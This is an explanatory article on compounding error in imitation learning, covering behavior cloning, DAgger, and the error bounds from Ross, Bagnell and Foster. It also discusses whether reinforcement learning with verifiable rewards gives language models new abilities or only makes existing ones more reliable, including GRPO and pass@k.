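# Compounding Error in Imitation Learning, and Whether Reinforcement Learning Adds Ability to Language Models or Only Elicits It

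## How models learn from demonstrations and from rewards

Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert's demonstrations of a task. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts, using a score for each attempt. Both methods are older than large language models, and developers now use them in sequence. They first train a model to predict text that people or other models wrote, and then run RL on what the model itself writes. Lambert reports in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) that RL now on balance uses more computing power than pre-training, the initial pass over web text.

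Researchers disagree about both methods. A model that learns by imitation trains only on situations the expert encountered, but in use its own mistakes can lead it into others. One mistake can then make later ones more likely or more serious, so that total error grows faster than linearly with the length of the task. This is called compounding error, and researchers disagree about when it happens and how much it affects language models. They also disagree about whether RL gives language models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Both disputes matter for training safe models, because safety training uses the same two methods.

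### From steering a kart to writing text

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart by copying a human player, called the expert. At each step the program receives an image of the track, which is the state, and picks a steering command, which is the action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The horizon, T, is the number of steps in the task, so a 100-second drive with ten steering decisions a second has T = 1,000.

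This is harder than labeling photographs because a policy's actions change later states, whereas a classifier's mistakes don't affect which photograph comes next. If a policy steers a little too far left, the next image has more grass in it, and the policy has to steer from there. Each policy therefore produces its own distribution of states, and the human player's distribution may contain very little grass.

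A language model fits the same description, as *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) explains. The prompt is the starting state. The action is the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the new state is the old text with that token added at the end. The model is the policy, since it assigns a probability to each possible next token given the text so far.

Agents are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line. For them, it is often more natural to count a whole turn as one action. The model issues a command, and the tool's output becomes part of the next state. Horizons are long even when counted in turns. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces Microsoft AI figures from one day of RL training, in which the company's software engineering tasks took a median of 93 minutes and 249 turns.

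### Copying the expert

Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. The developer records what the expert did in each state and trains the policy to predict those actions by supervised learning. The policy never has to act in its environment during training.

For a language model, the training objective is to make this sum as large as possible over the example texts:

log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(a_T | s_T)

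Here π is the model, a_t is the example's token at position t, and s_t is the prompt plus the example's earlier tokens. Foster and colleagues point out that this is the standard next-token objective of pre-training, so pre-training is behavior cloning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example responses, uses the same objective on different texts, often worked solutions written by people or a stronger model.

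Foster and colleagues allow the expert to be any policy, and measure success by how close the learner comes to it. The theory therefore applies to models trained on web text, even though the people who wrote it are often not experts. A perfect clone of people who make arithmetic mistakes would make them too.

In the sum above, every s_t consists of the writer's own tokens, but when the model is in use, every state after the first contains tokens that the model chose. This difference between the states in the training data and the states the trained model produces is called distribution shift, and it causes compounding error. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that, in the worst case, the resulting error grows with the square of the horizon.

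### Learning from a checker

Mathematics and programming have a convenient property: a computer can often check an answer without knowing how to find it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) exploits this. The usual methods resemble Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. For a single question it works like this:

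1. The current model writes a group of answers. Shao and colleagues sampled 64.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the final result is correct (or the program passes its tests) and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from r and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. An update to the model's weights makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage likelier, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

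Suppose the group has eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Success on a question the model usually fails thus counts for more than success on an easy one. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. (In *DeepSeekMath* itself a trained reward model supplied the scores in step 2. RLVR puts an automatic check in its place.)

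GRPO, as Shao and colleagues wrote it, also limits how much the model changes in two ways. First, the objective gives no further gain for moving a token's probability past a set limit in a single round of updates. Second, a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a frozen reference copy, with the drift measured by KL divergence. KL divergence between two distributions is the average, over outputs drawn from the first, of the logarithm of the output's probability under the first divided by its probability under the second. Many recent RLVR systems leave this penalty out, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

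Shao and colleagues also put SFT and GRPO into one formula, which shows that they are mechanically similar. Both methods change the probability of particular tokens. In SFT, the tokens come from a fixed set of examples, and each has a weight of one. In GRPO, the tokens come from the model's own answers, and each is weighted by its advantage, which can be negative and so make the token less likely.

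### Whose outputs the model trains on

Training is on-policy when the model learns from its own outputs, as in GRPO, and off-policy when it learns from outputs from another source, as in SFT on a teacher's solutions.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from an AI company, uses chess to explain the tradeoff between imitation and RL. Off-policy imitation is like watching a grandmaster. A novice can learn from every move but will seldom reach the same positions. RL is like playing without a coach. The novice learns from positions in their own games, but the only feedback is a win or a loss at the end, which doesn't show which move decided the game. The simple form of GRPO above has the same limitation because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. It makes correct steps in a failed solution less likely and mistakes in a successful solution more likely.

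On-policy data and rewards are usually used together, so it is hard to tell which one helps. One comparison by Shao and colleagues comes close to separating them. They further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model on correct answers only, with no penalty for wrong ones. The answers came from the frozen SFT model in one version and from the model as it changed during training in the other. The two versions did about equally well early on, when they were sampling from nearly the same model, but the on-policy version later pulled clearly ahead on both benchmarks. Fresh on-policy data therefore helped this small model even without negative feedback. GRPO, which also makes bad answers less likely, did better still.

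### Counting successes over many attempts

Claims about what a model can do depend on how many tries it gets. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k sampled attempts. For one problem, if each attempt succeeds with probability p independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has probability p = 0.01 of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 500.

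A benchmark's pass@k score averages the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds over problems of very different difficulty. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems on which single attempts by the model Codex succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 independent attempts, at least one success is almost certain on the two easier problems and has a 39% chance on the hardest. The score at high k therefore depends almost entirely on problems the model rarely solves, while those problems hardly affect the score at k = 1. This is why RL can move pass@1 and pass@k in opposite directions.

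In practice p is unknown, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead draw n attempts (200 in their case), count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one correct one.

The formula also gives the chance that GRPO has a correct answer to learn from. At p = 0.01, a group of 64 answers has a 47% chance of containing at least one correct answer. At p = 0.000001, the chance is about 1 in 16,000, so nearly all the computation spent on the question is wasted.

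### Three meanings of "adds ability"

Suppose a model solves a problem after RL that it failed before. The base model is the model before the RL stage under study, and "RL added the ability" could mean any of these:

- **New in principle.** The base model gave every correct solution a probability of exactly zero.
- **Newly within reach.** The base model gave correct solutions some probability, but too little to find one within a stated number of samples. The trained model finds one.
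- **More reliable.** The base model could already find a solution within that number of samples, and the trained model succeeds on a larger share of attempts.

Language models almost never meet the condition for "new in principle". The last stage of the network uses a function called softmax to turn each token's score into a probability that is always above zero. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Invisible Leash*. (Some sampling settings discard the least likely tokens, but then the sampler, not the model, sets their probability to zero.) Positive probability is a very weak property. A program that picked 1,000 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce any given 1,000-token proof with probability 10^−5000, but we would not say it can prove theorems.

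The line between reach and reliability depends on the number of samples. Suppose RL raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 0.001 to 0.5. A researcher who draws 100 samples from the base model will see no success about 90% of the time, and may well report that RL added a new ability. A researcher who draws 5,000 will almost certainly find a solution and report better reliability, even though the change in the model is the same. A claim that RL "expands" or "does not expand" what a model can do therefore means little without the number of samples, k.

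Wu and colleagues tested real models on a set of hard graph-coloring puzzles. RL raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts per puzzle, the base model and the RL-trained model both solved every puzzle. By the definitions above, this is a gain in reliability, though a user who gets one answer per question would notice a large difference. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models also caught up on many benchmarks when given many attempts. The debate about RL has largely been about how to interpret that result.

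The "base model's" earlier training also matters. In the graph-coloring comparison, that model had already had SFT on reasoning written by a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Developers now include worked reasoning in training well before RL starts, and Lambert doubts whether a true base model, with minimal ability to reason step by step, still exists even inside the labs. When RL only makes an ability more reliable, the model may have learned that ability from earlier imitation.

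### Why the two disputes belong together

Researchers in both fields study what changes when a model trains on situations it produced itself. In imitation learning, the classic remedy for compounding error is to let the learner act and have the expert say what it would have done in the states the learner reached. Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm does this. RL also trains the learner on states it reached itself, but uses a score instead of an expert's actions. In on-policy distillation, which falls between the two, the student model writes and a stronger teacher model grades each token. Thinking Machines names DAgger as an inspiration for this method.

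Long tasks also make it harder to tell whether training has made a model more reliable or given it a new ability. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, every step has to be right, and steps fail independently. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task less than once in a billion attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes about 13% of the time. This improvement looks like greater reliability when measured on single steps, but like a new ability when measured on whole tasks, because no realistic amount of sampling would have found a success before. Real tasks are rarely this simple, since some mistakes can be undone and others make the next mistake more likely.

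## Why copying errors can grow with the square of task length

Robotics researchers encountered compounding error as early as 1989, when Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer Carnegie Mellon University's NavLab vehicle from coarse camera images. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) calls this the seminal work of imitation learning. Pomerleau drove while the system recorded images and steering angles, and the network learned to predict the angle from the image. Such recordings contain few images from near the edge of the road, so Pomerleau also generated synthetic images and gave extra weight to hard examples. A general theorem about the size of the problem appeared two decades later.

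### The T²ε bound

Give each step of a task a cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of running policy π for T steps. Call the expert π*, and suppose for simplicity that it always picks the same action in a given state. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action, averaged over the states the expert visits. A developer can estimate ε by testing the learner on demonstrations held back from training. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that

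J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The bound holds for every cost function in that range, including one the learner never sees.

Sokolov (2018) gives the proof in symbols in *Behavioral Cloning*. It is based on the learner's first mistake. Let ε_t be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step t, measured on the states the expert is in at that step. Since ε is the average of ε_t over the T steps, the ε_t sum to Tε. Suppose the learner and the expert start in the same state and get the same random outcomes.

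1. Until their first disagreement, they pass through the same states and pay the same costs.
2. The first disagreement therefore happens in a state that the expert also reached. The probability that it happens at step t is at most ε_t.
3. The probability that it has happened by step t is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_t.
4. After the first disagreement, the learner may be in a state the expert never visited, and ε gives no information about its behavior there. The proof assumes the worst, which is that the learner pays 1 at every step and the expert pays 0. The expected extra cost at step t is then at most ε₁ + … + ε_t.
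5. Adding this up over all T steps counts ε₁ T times, ε₂ T − 1 times, and so on down to ε_T, which it counts once:

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Tε₁ + (T − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_T ≤ T(ε₁ + … + ε_T) = T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil.

### Walking along a cliff

A simple example comes close to this upper bound, which shows that the bound is not far too pessimistic. An expert and a learner each walk along a narrow cliff path for T steps. The expert never steps off and incurs no loss. The learner steps off with probability ε at each step, and once it falls, it incurs a loss of 1 on that step and every later one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, call this kind of problem CLIFF and describe it as folklore.

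The chance that the learner has fallen by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Adding this up over all the steps gives the expected cost:

T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε

When Tε is small, this is about T²ε/2, or half the bound. With ε = 0.001, the expected cost is about 4.9 for T = 100 and 368 for T = 1,000, so a task ten times as long has about 75 times the expected cost. The growth is less than a hundredfold because the cost of a run can't exceed T, and at T = 1,000 about 63% of runs already end in a fall. The learner makes at most one mistake per run, and the cost depends on how long that mistake lasts.

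Ross and Bagnell found an example that reaches the bound exactly, and Sokolov works through it. With probability εT, the learner makes a mistake on the first step and enters a state the expert never visits, where it picks the wrong action every time. These later errors don't count towards ε, because ε is an average over the expert's states only. The measured error is therefore εT on one step out of T, which averages to ε, while the expected cost is εT × T = T²ε.

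Errors can also accumulate without a cliff. Kääriäinen had already shown this in 2006 with a program that labels a sequence from left to right, using the previous label to help predict the next. Suppose every correct label in a sequence is the same, and the program repeats the previous label with probability 1 − ε and switches otherwise. During training the previous label is always correct, so the program's error rate is ε. In use, the program sees its own previous label, so after one switch its labels stay wrong until it switches again. The chance that label t is wrong is (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2, which starts near ε and rises towards one half.

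The table compares these examples with the case in which mistakes don't affect later steps. All the figures are for ε = 0.001.

| | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes with no effect on later steps (Tε) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Kääriäinen's label sequence | 4.7 | 284 |
| Cliff path, equal risk at each step | 4.9 | 368 |
| Upper bound (T²ε) | 10 | 1,000 |

T can be shorter than the full task. As Bagnell points out, it depends on how long one mistake can keep causing trouble. If a driver makes 10,000 steering decisions but the effects of any error disappear within 20 decisions, the effective horizon is closer to 20.

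### Recoverability

The T²ε bound assumes the worst possible result at every step after the first mistake, because the learner's error on the expert's states doesn't show how the learner behaves in other states. Ross and colleagues therefore measured the error on the states the learner visits. They also asked how much damage a single wrong action would do if the expert took over immediately afterwards.

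Let Q_t(s, a) be the expected cost, from step t to the end, of taking action a in state s and then handing control to the expert. The recoverability, u, is a number large enough that

Q_t(s, a) − Q_t(s, π*(s)) ≤ u

for every action a and every state s that the learner can reach at step t. In other words, u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when an expert cleans up after it. If the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the learner's own states, then

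J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The proof compares the learner with the expert through a chain of hybrid policies. Let M_t be the policy that follows the learner for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. M₀ is then the expert and M_T is the learner, so the gap between them is the sum of T small changes:

J(π) − J(π*) = [J(M₁) − J(M₀)] + [J(M₂) − J(M₁)] + … + [J(M_T) − J(M_{T−1})]

The middle terms cancel. Each remaining bracket is the difference in cost between M_t and M_{t−1}. Both policies follow the learner for the first t − 1 steps, so they reach the same states with the same probabilities. At step t, M_t takes the learner's action and M_{t−1} takes the expert's, and both follow the expert after that. Their costs can differ only if the learner and the expert disagree at step t, and then by at most u. Each bracket is therefore at most u times the probability of disagreement at that step,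 and the T brackets add up to at most uTε.

Whether the bound uTε improves on T²ε depends on the task. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025) compares a walk across a wide, flat field with one along a mountain ridge. On the field, a bad step is easy to correct, so u is small. If an expert needs at most five steps to undo any mistake, u is at most 5, and uTε is at most 5 when T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001. On the ridge, no expert can help someone who has fallen, so u is as large as T and uTε becomes T²ε.

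The size of u also depends on how cost is defined. If the only cost is disagreeing with the expert, u is at most 1, because no further disagreements occur once the expert takes over.

Behavior cloning can fail badly even when u is small. In Ross and Bagnell's three-state example, the expert would have acted differently in the bad state, but the learner had no demonstrations from there to copy. Swamy and colleagues contrast a similar problem, LOOP, with CLIFF. One mistake can ruin the rest of the run in both, but only in LOOP is there an action that recovers from it. An expert who labels the states the learner reaches in LOOP can therefore teach it that action.

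*Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026) concludes that interaction is necessary, because recordings of the expert can't show whether a policy recovers from its own mistakes, and that it is sufficient when the task allows recovery. The claim that interaction is necessary is a worst-case result. Later proofs show that plain behavior cloning can avoid the quadratic growth under other assumptions and with a different measure of training error.

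### How DAgger works

The uTε bound is only useful if a developer can find a policy with a low error on its own states. This is circular, because the states depend on the policy and the policy depends on the training data. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' way out. It is the standard algorithm for interactive imitation, in which the expert labels states that the learner reached. It goes like this:

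1. Start with an empty dataset D and any initial policy π₁.
2. In round i, build a mixed policy for collecting data. At each step it uses the expert's action with probability β_i and the current learner's action, from π_i, with probability 1 − β_i.
3. Run the mixed policy for T steps, one or more times, and record the states it visits.
4. Have the expert label each of those states with the action it would take there.
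5. Add the labeled states to D, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train the next policy, π_{i+1}, on all of D by ordinary supervised learning.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for N rounds, then return the policy that does best in validation.

Usually β₁ = 1, so the expert chooses every action in the first round and π₂ is an ordinary behavior clone. The simplest version sets β to zero from the second round on, so the learner chooses every action and the expert only supplies labels for the dataset. Another option is to reduce β gradually, for instance by halving it each round. Early policies are often so bad that they spend most of their time in states a better policy would never reach, and a little help from the expert makes the data more varied. The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds goes to zero.

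Keeping the old data also matters, because a policy trained only on the latest round might learn to get back from the edge of the road but forget how to drive in the middle.

### Why "no regret" is enough

The proof that DAgger works comes from online learning theory, which does not assume that future data will resemble past data. In each round, the learner makes a choice before seeing that round's loss, which an adversary may pick. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

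Swamy gives a small example with three options. The first has a loss of 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even ones, the second does the reverse, and the third always has a loss of 0.01. A learner that always picks the option that was best in the previous round has a loss of 1 in every round after the first. A no-regret learner must eventually settle on the third option.

In imitation learning, each choice is a policy. The loss in round i, ℓ_i(π), is the probability that policy π disagrees with the expert on the states visited in that round. In the simple case where β = 0, the current learner, π_i, visits those states itself, so its loss, ℓ_i(π_i), is its error on its own states, which is the quantity needed for the uTε bound.

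The no-regret property gives

average of ℓ_i(π_i) over N rounds ≤ ε_N + γ_N

Here ε_N is the average error of the best single policy on the data from all N rounds, and γ_N is the average regret, which shrinks towards zero. Since some policy in the sequence must do at least as well as the average, at least one π_i has an error of no more than ε_N + γ_N on its own states. Putting this into the uTε bound, Ross and colleagues showed that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, DAgger has produced a policy with

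J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

where O(1) is a constant that doesn't grow with T.

Training on all the data so far, a method known as Follow the Leader, is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). Intuitively, as Duisterhof and colleagues explain, each new batch is a smaller share of the dataset than the last, so the policy changes less each time. The states it visits also change less, so the old data becomes a good guide to those it will visit next.

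This guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence, or to one picked at random, but not necessarily to the last. It also depends on ε_N being small, meaning that some policy of the chosen type can imitate the expert well across all the situations the learners encountered. This was a problem for a drone Bagnell describes, which was trained with DAgger and flew through dense forest almost as well as its human pilot. The drone had no memory, so it would sometimes dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit the same tree sideways while avoiding another. More labels would not have fixed that. The guarantee also doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex, although Bagnell reports that the method often works well where the proof doesn't apply.

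The theoretical bound on how much data DAgger needs is also pessimistic. With only a few runs per round, Ross and colleagues' guarantee requires on the order of u²T² rounds. For u = 5 and T = 1,000, that is about 25 million rounds, ignoring constants, while their experiments used 20.

### Forward training, SMILe and AggreVaTe

Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper already contained two interactive methods. Forward training learns a separate policy for each time step, training each one on the states that the earlier policies lead to. This removes the distribution shift but takes T policies, which is impractical for long tasks. SMILe starts with the expert choosing every action and, with each round, makes it a little more likely that the newly trained policies choose instead. The final policy picks at random among the trained policies at every step, including the bad ones. SMILe was modeled on SEARN,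 which Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, designed for tasks such as labeling the words of a sentence one after another.

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) introduces AggreVaTe, which fixes a weakness in DAgger. DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. Suppose that once a car has gone over a cliff, the expert just keeps the wheel straight. This is very easy to imitate, so DAgger may learn a policy that drives off the cliff immediately and agrees with the expert from then on. AggreVaTe runs the learner up to a random moment, tries an action, lets the expert finish the task, and records the total penalty from that moment on. It then trains the policy to choose actions with low recorded penalties.

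AggreVaTe has a weakness when the expert is much better than the learner can ever be. For example, if the expert can drive safely along a narrow cliff road, the recorded costs favor that road, even if the learner would fall off it and could have taken a longer, safer route.

### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In the first game, Super Tux Kart, the racing game from the previous section, they used a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point, and counted falls per lap. The policy was a linear function of an image shrunk to 25 × 19 pixels. Each method ran for 20 rounds, with one lap of data (about 1,000 labeled images) per round.

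Behavior cloning didn't improve as the human player supplied more laps, which were all much alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. Bagnell reports that it fell about three to four times per lap. SMILe still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell after five rounds, and after 15 it had a policy that never fell. The linear policy was evidently good enough for the task, so the problem with behavior cloning was which states its data came from.

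In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner saw only a description of the squares around Mario and chose which of four buttons to press. Ross and colleagues collected 5,000 labeled states per round for 20 rounds, and measured how far Mario got on randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger averaged 2,980 units when the expert controlled only the first round and 3,030 when the expert's probability of control, β, halved each round. It beat SMILe and every SEARN setting they tried.

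Behavior cloning again stopped improving with more data, because the expert always jumped well before an obstacle and the recordings never showed what to do when standing right up against one. The cloned Mario would walk into an obstacle and stay there. DAgger's learners got stuck too at first, but the expert then labeled those states, and later policies learned to jump free. Mixing in some of the expert's actions may have helped slightly, because an occasional one freed Mario and the rest of the run produced more useful data.

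The handwriting task was to read words one letter at a time, with the previous predicted letter as an extra input. The dataset had about 6,600 words and 52,000 characters. Ross and colleagues trained on nine tenths of it and tested on the rest, rotating through all ten parts. Reading each letter on its own got 82% of characters right. Adding the previous letter, which was always the correct one during training, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger reached 85.5%. DAgger's smaller gain on this task makes sense because a wrong letter changes only a small part of the next input, and the model can still use the image of the next letter to predict it correctly.

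These experiments are good evidence that a policy's own mistakes can lead it into states where it does badly, and that training on labels from those states helps. None of them varied task length to see how the error grew, so they are weaker evidence for the T² law. They also used linear models, which may generalize to unfamiliar states less well than a large neural network would.

### An expert for every state

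DAgger's main drawback is how much of the expert's time it takes. The expert must be available throughout training and label every state the learner reaches, however strange. The Mario experiment required 100,000 labels, which was feasible because the expert was a program. Judah, Fern and Dietterich, in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, object that DAgger and its predecessors query the expert so often that they are impractical with human experts and resource-intensive with automated ones.

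Many of those labels may also be worthless. Judah and colleagues give the example of a bicycle that will fall whatever the rider does, so asking an expert what to do wastes the expert's effort. They propose letting the learner choose which states to ask about, and show that this can take far fewer labels in some settings.

Labeling is also awkward for a person. In the simple version of DAgger, as Bagnell describes it, the teacher supplies a steering angle for each image while the learner steers, so the teacher has to keep giving sensible corrections that have no immediate effect on the car. For language-model agents, a stronger model can do the labeling instead, provided it can recover from the weaker model's mistakes.

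## When the quadratic growth disappears and when it gets worse

The T²ε bound takes the error rate ε as given and leaves open how many demonstrations are needed to make ε small. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that, after seeing a single run of the expert, behavior cloning perfectly solves even the example that reaches the bound. Quadratic growth could therefore be inherent to imitation or only a result of this way of analyzing it. Later theorems show that whether error grows quadratically depends on what the learner can represent, how consistent the expert is, and whether the actions are discrete or continuous.

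### A separate rule for every step

Rajaraman and colleagues asked how well any algorithm could do with n demonstrations of a task with S states. Their learner starts with no idea how states relate to one another. What the expert does in one state reveals nothing about the next state, or even about the same state one step later. They proved that for every such learner there is a task on which the expected extra cost is at least, up to a constant factor,

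ST²/n

The quadratic term arises as it did on the cliff path, with S/n in place of ε. At each step, there is a chance of about S/n that the learner is in a state it has no example for. It then has to guess, and in the hard task a wrong guess ruins every later step. If the task is twice as long, the learner therefore needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the extra cost the same.

Plain behavior cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, so no other algorithm does much better in the worst case, including DAgger and other methods that let the learner act and query the expert. In a state it has never reached, the learner has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads. This is consistent with DAgger's uTε guarantee, because mistakes in the hard task are permanent and u is as large as T. When u is small, queries help this kind of learner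 by replacing one factor of T with u.

Knowing how the environment works also helps. Rajaraman and colleagues gave the learner an exact model of where each action leads. Their algorithm copies the expert in every state that appears in the demonstrations. In other states, it picks actions that keep its distribution of states close to the expert's. Its expected total reward then falls short of the expert's by at most about ST^(3/2)/n. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proved that no algorithm can improve on the exponent 3/2 in general. The paper explains the gain with the example of a driver who has left the road. If the driver knows where each turn leads, they can plan a way back even if no demonstration shows it.

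### Comparing whole runs

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, uses the same weights at every step rather than learning a separate rule for each, so an example at step 5 also trains it for step 6. Foster and colleagues showed that sharing weights this way can remove the quadratic growth without any queries to the expert.

Suppose the learner chooses among m candidate policies, and the expert's policy is one of them. Suppose also that the expert is deterministic, and that the total cost of a run is never more than R. If the learner minimizes log loss, the next-token objective from the first section, then with probability at least 1 − δ

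J(π) ≤ J(π*) + 8R log(2m/δ)/n

The horizon T doesn't appear. (A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, so for real models a measure of the network's complexity has to replace log m.)

The key is to count mistakes per run instead of per step. Let q be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during a run.

1. If they never disagree, the learner's run costs the same as the expert's. If they do, it costs at most R more. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Rq.
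2. It doesn't matter whether the learner or the expert is in control when q is measured. As in the earlier proof, both pass through the same states until they first disagree, so q is the same either way. Distribution shift therefore adds nothing to q.
3. The demonstrations limit q directly. A deterministic candidate that disagrees with the expert on a share q of runs has a probability of only (1 − q)^n of matching all n demonstrations. The chance that any such candidate survives is at most m(1 − q)^n, which is below δ once q is larger than log(m/δ)/n.

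With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, q is at most about 1.8%, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. Longer runs give a bad candidate more chances to go wrong, but they also make it easier to detect from the demonstrations.

The older theorem still holds, because q is at most Tε and setting R = T in step 1 gives T²ε again. The improvement comes from bounding q directly from the data instead of through ε.

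Step 3 assumes that the learner matches every demonstrated action, which real training seldom achieves. If the learner minimizes the number of wrong actions and a few remain, a factor of T can return. Log loss is less sensitive to such errors because it measures whole runs: its sum over a run is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to all the expert's actions in that run. Foster and colleagues proved that stopping slightly short of the minimum log loss adds only a term proportional to R.

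The next table gives their bounds on the extra cost, leaving out constants. Here m₁ is the number of candidate rules for a single step.

| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost capped at R, whatever the length | R log m / n | TR log m₁ / n |
| A cost of up to 1 at every step (R = T) | T log m / n | T² log m₁ / n |

If a checker either accepts or rejects a proof, the task belongs in the top row, with R = 1. Rajaraman and colleagues studied the case in the bottom right cell, so the two results agree.

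Interaction can't improve the bound in the bottom left cell in general. Foster and colleagues constructed a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which u is 1 and every algorithm still does worse than the expert by an amount of order T/n. DAgger can still help for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. In one of their examples, the expert chooses its first action by a complicated random rule, and a simple second action can repair a bad first one. Behavior cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger only has to learn the repair.

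### Tests at different lengths

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on tasks whose length they could vary. The experts were neural networks, and each learner had the same architecture as its expert, so the learner could represent the expert's policy. They scaled the rewards so that the maximum total didn't grow with T.

For a given number of demonstrations, the gap between learner and expert hardly changed as runs went from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure has to walk to the right. The gap shrank slightly in Beamrider, an Atari game where the player shoots enemies. One likely reason is that a 500-step demonstration contains ten times as many labeled actions as a 50-step one. These results therefore don't show that a fixed number of labeled actions works as well for long tasks as for short ones.

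The language task was to complete a string of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. Both the expert and the learner were small transformers. This time the error did grow with length. Foster and colleagues attribute the growth to the task, since longer strings need a more complex policy, which makes log m larger. In support, they found that a complexity measure based on the size of the expert's weights also rose with T. In a simple driving game, both the complexity measure and the error rose only a little.

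That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation across two tasks, using a rough measure of complexity. The explanation also limits what the theorem implies for language models. The bound is independent of T only if longer tasks don't need a more complex policy than shorter ones, and a 10,000-token proof may well need one.

### Experts who vary or make slips

People asked the same question twice seldom write the same answer, and developers usually sample a teacher model's answers at random. For such stochastic experts, counting disagreements doesn't work, because even a perfect copy would often choose a different word. Foster and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that the two policies give to whole runs. In the worst case, the extra cost is then about

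R √(log m / n)

Halving the error now takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert. If R is fixed, the number of demonstrations still doesn't depend on T. If every step has its own cost, so that R = T, the number needed to keep the total extra cost fixed grows in proportion to T². No algorithm avoids this in the worst case, even with queries. The number grows only in proportion to T if no single action can change the expected total cost by more than a constant. This condition is similar to requiring u to be small, but it also limits how much better than the expert an action can be.

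In all these results, the learner is supposed to reproduce the expert's randomness. A developer may instead want to copy what the expert meant to do, without the mistakes. Behavior cloning is much less efficient at this. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the factor (1 − η)^(−T), where η is the noise level at each step. With η = 1%, this factor is about 2.7 for T = 100 and about 23,000 for T = 1,000. Some exponential growth is unavoidable when the learner has only recorded demonstrations, even if the expert would act deterministically without the noise. The paper finds that on-policy distillation is the optimal way to learn from such noisy feedback.

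### When the model can't represent the expert

The results so far assume that the learner could in principle copy the expert exactly. A small model that imitates a much larger one probably can't, and neither can a model of limited size trained on all the text on the internet. This is called misspecification. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that misspecification brings back error growth, even with unlimited data.

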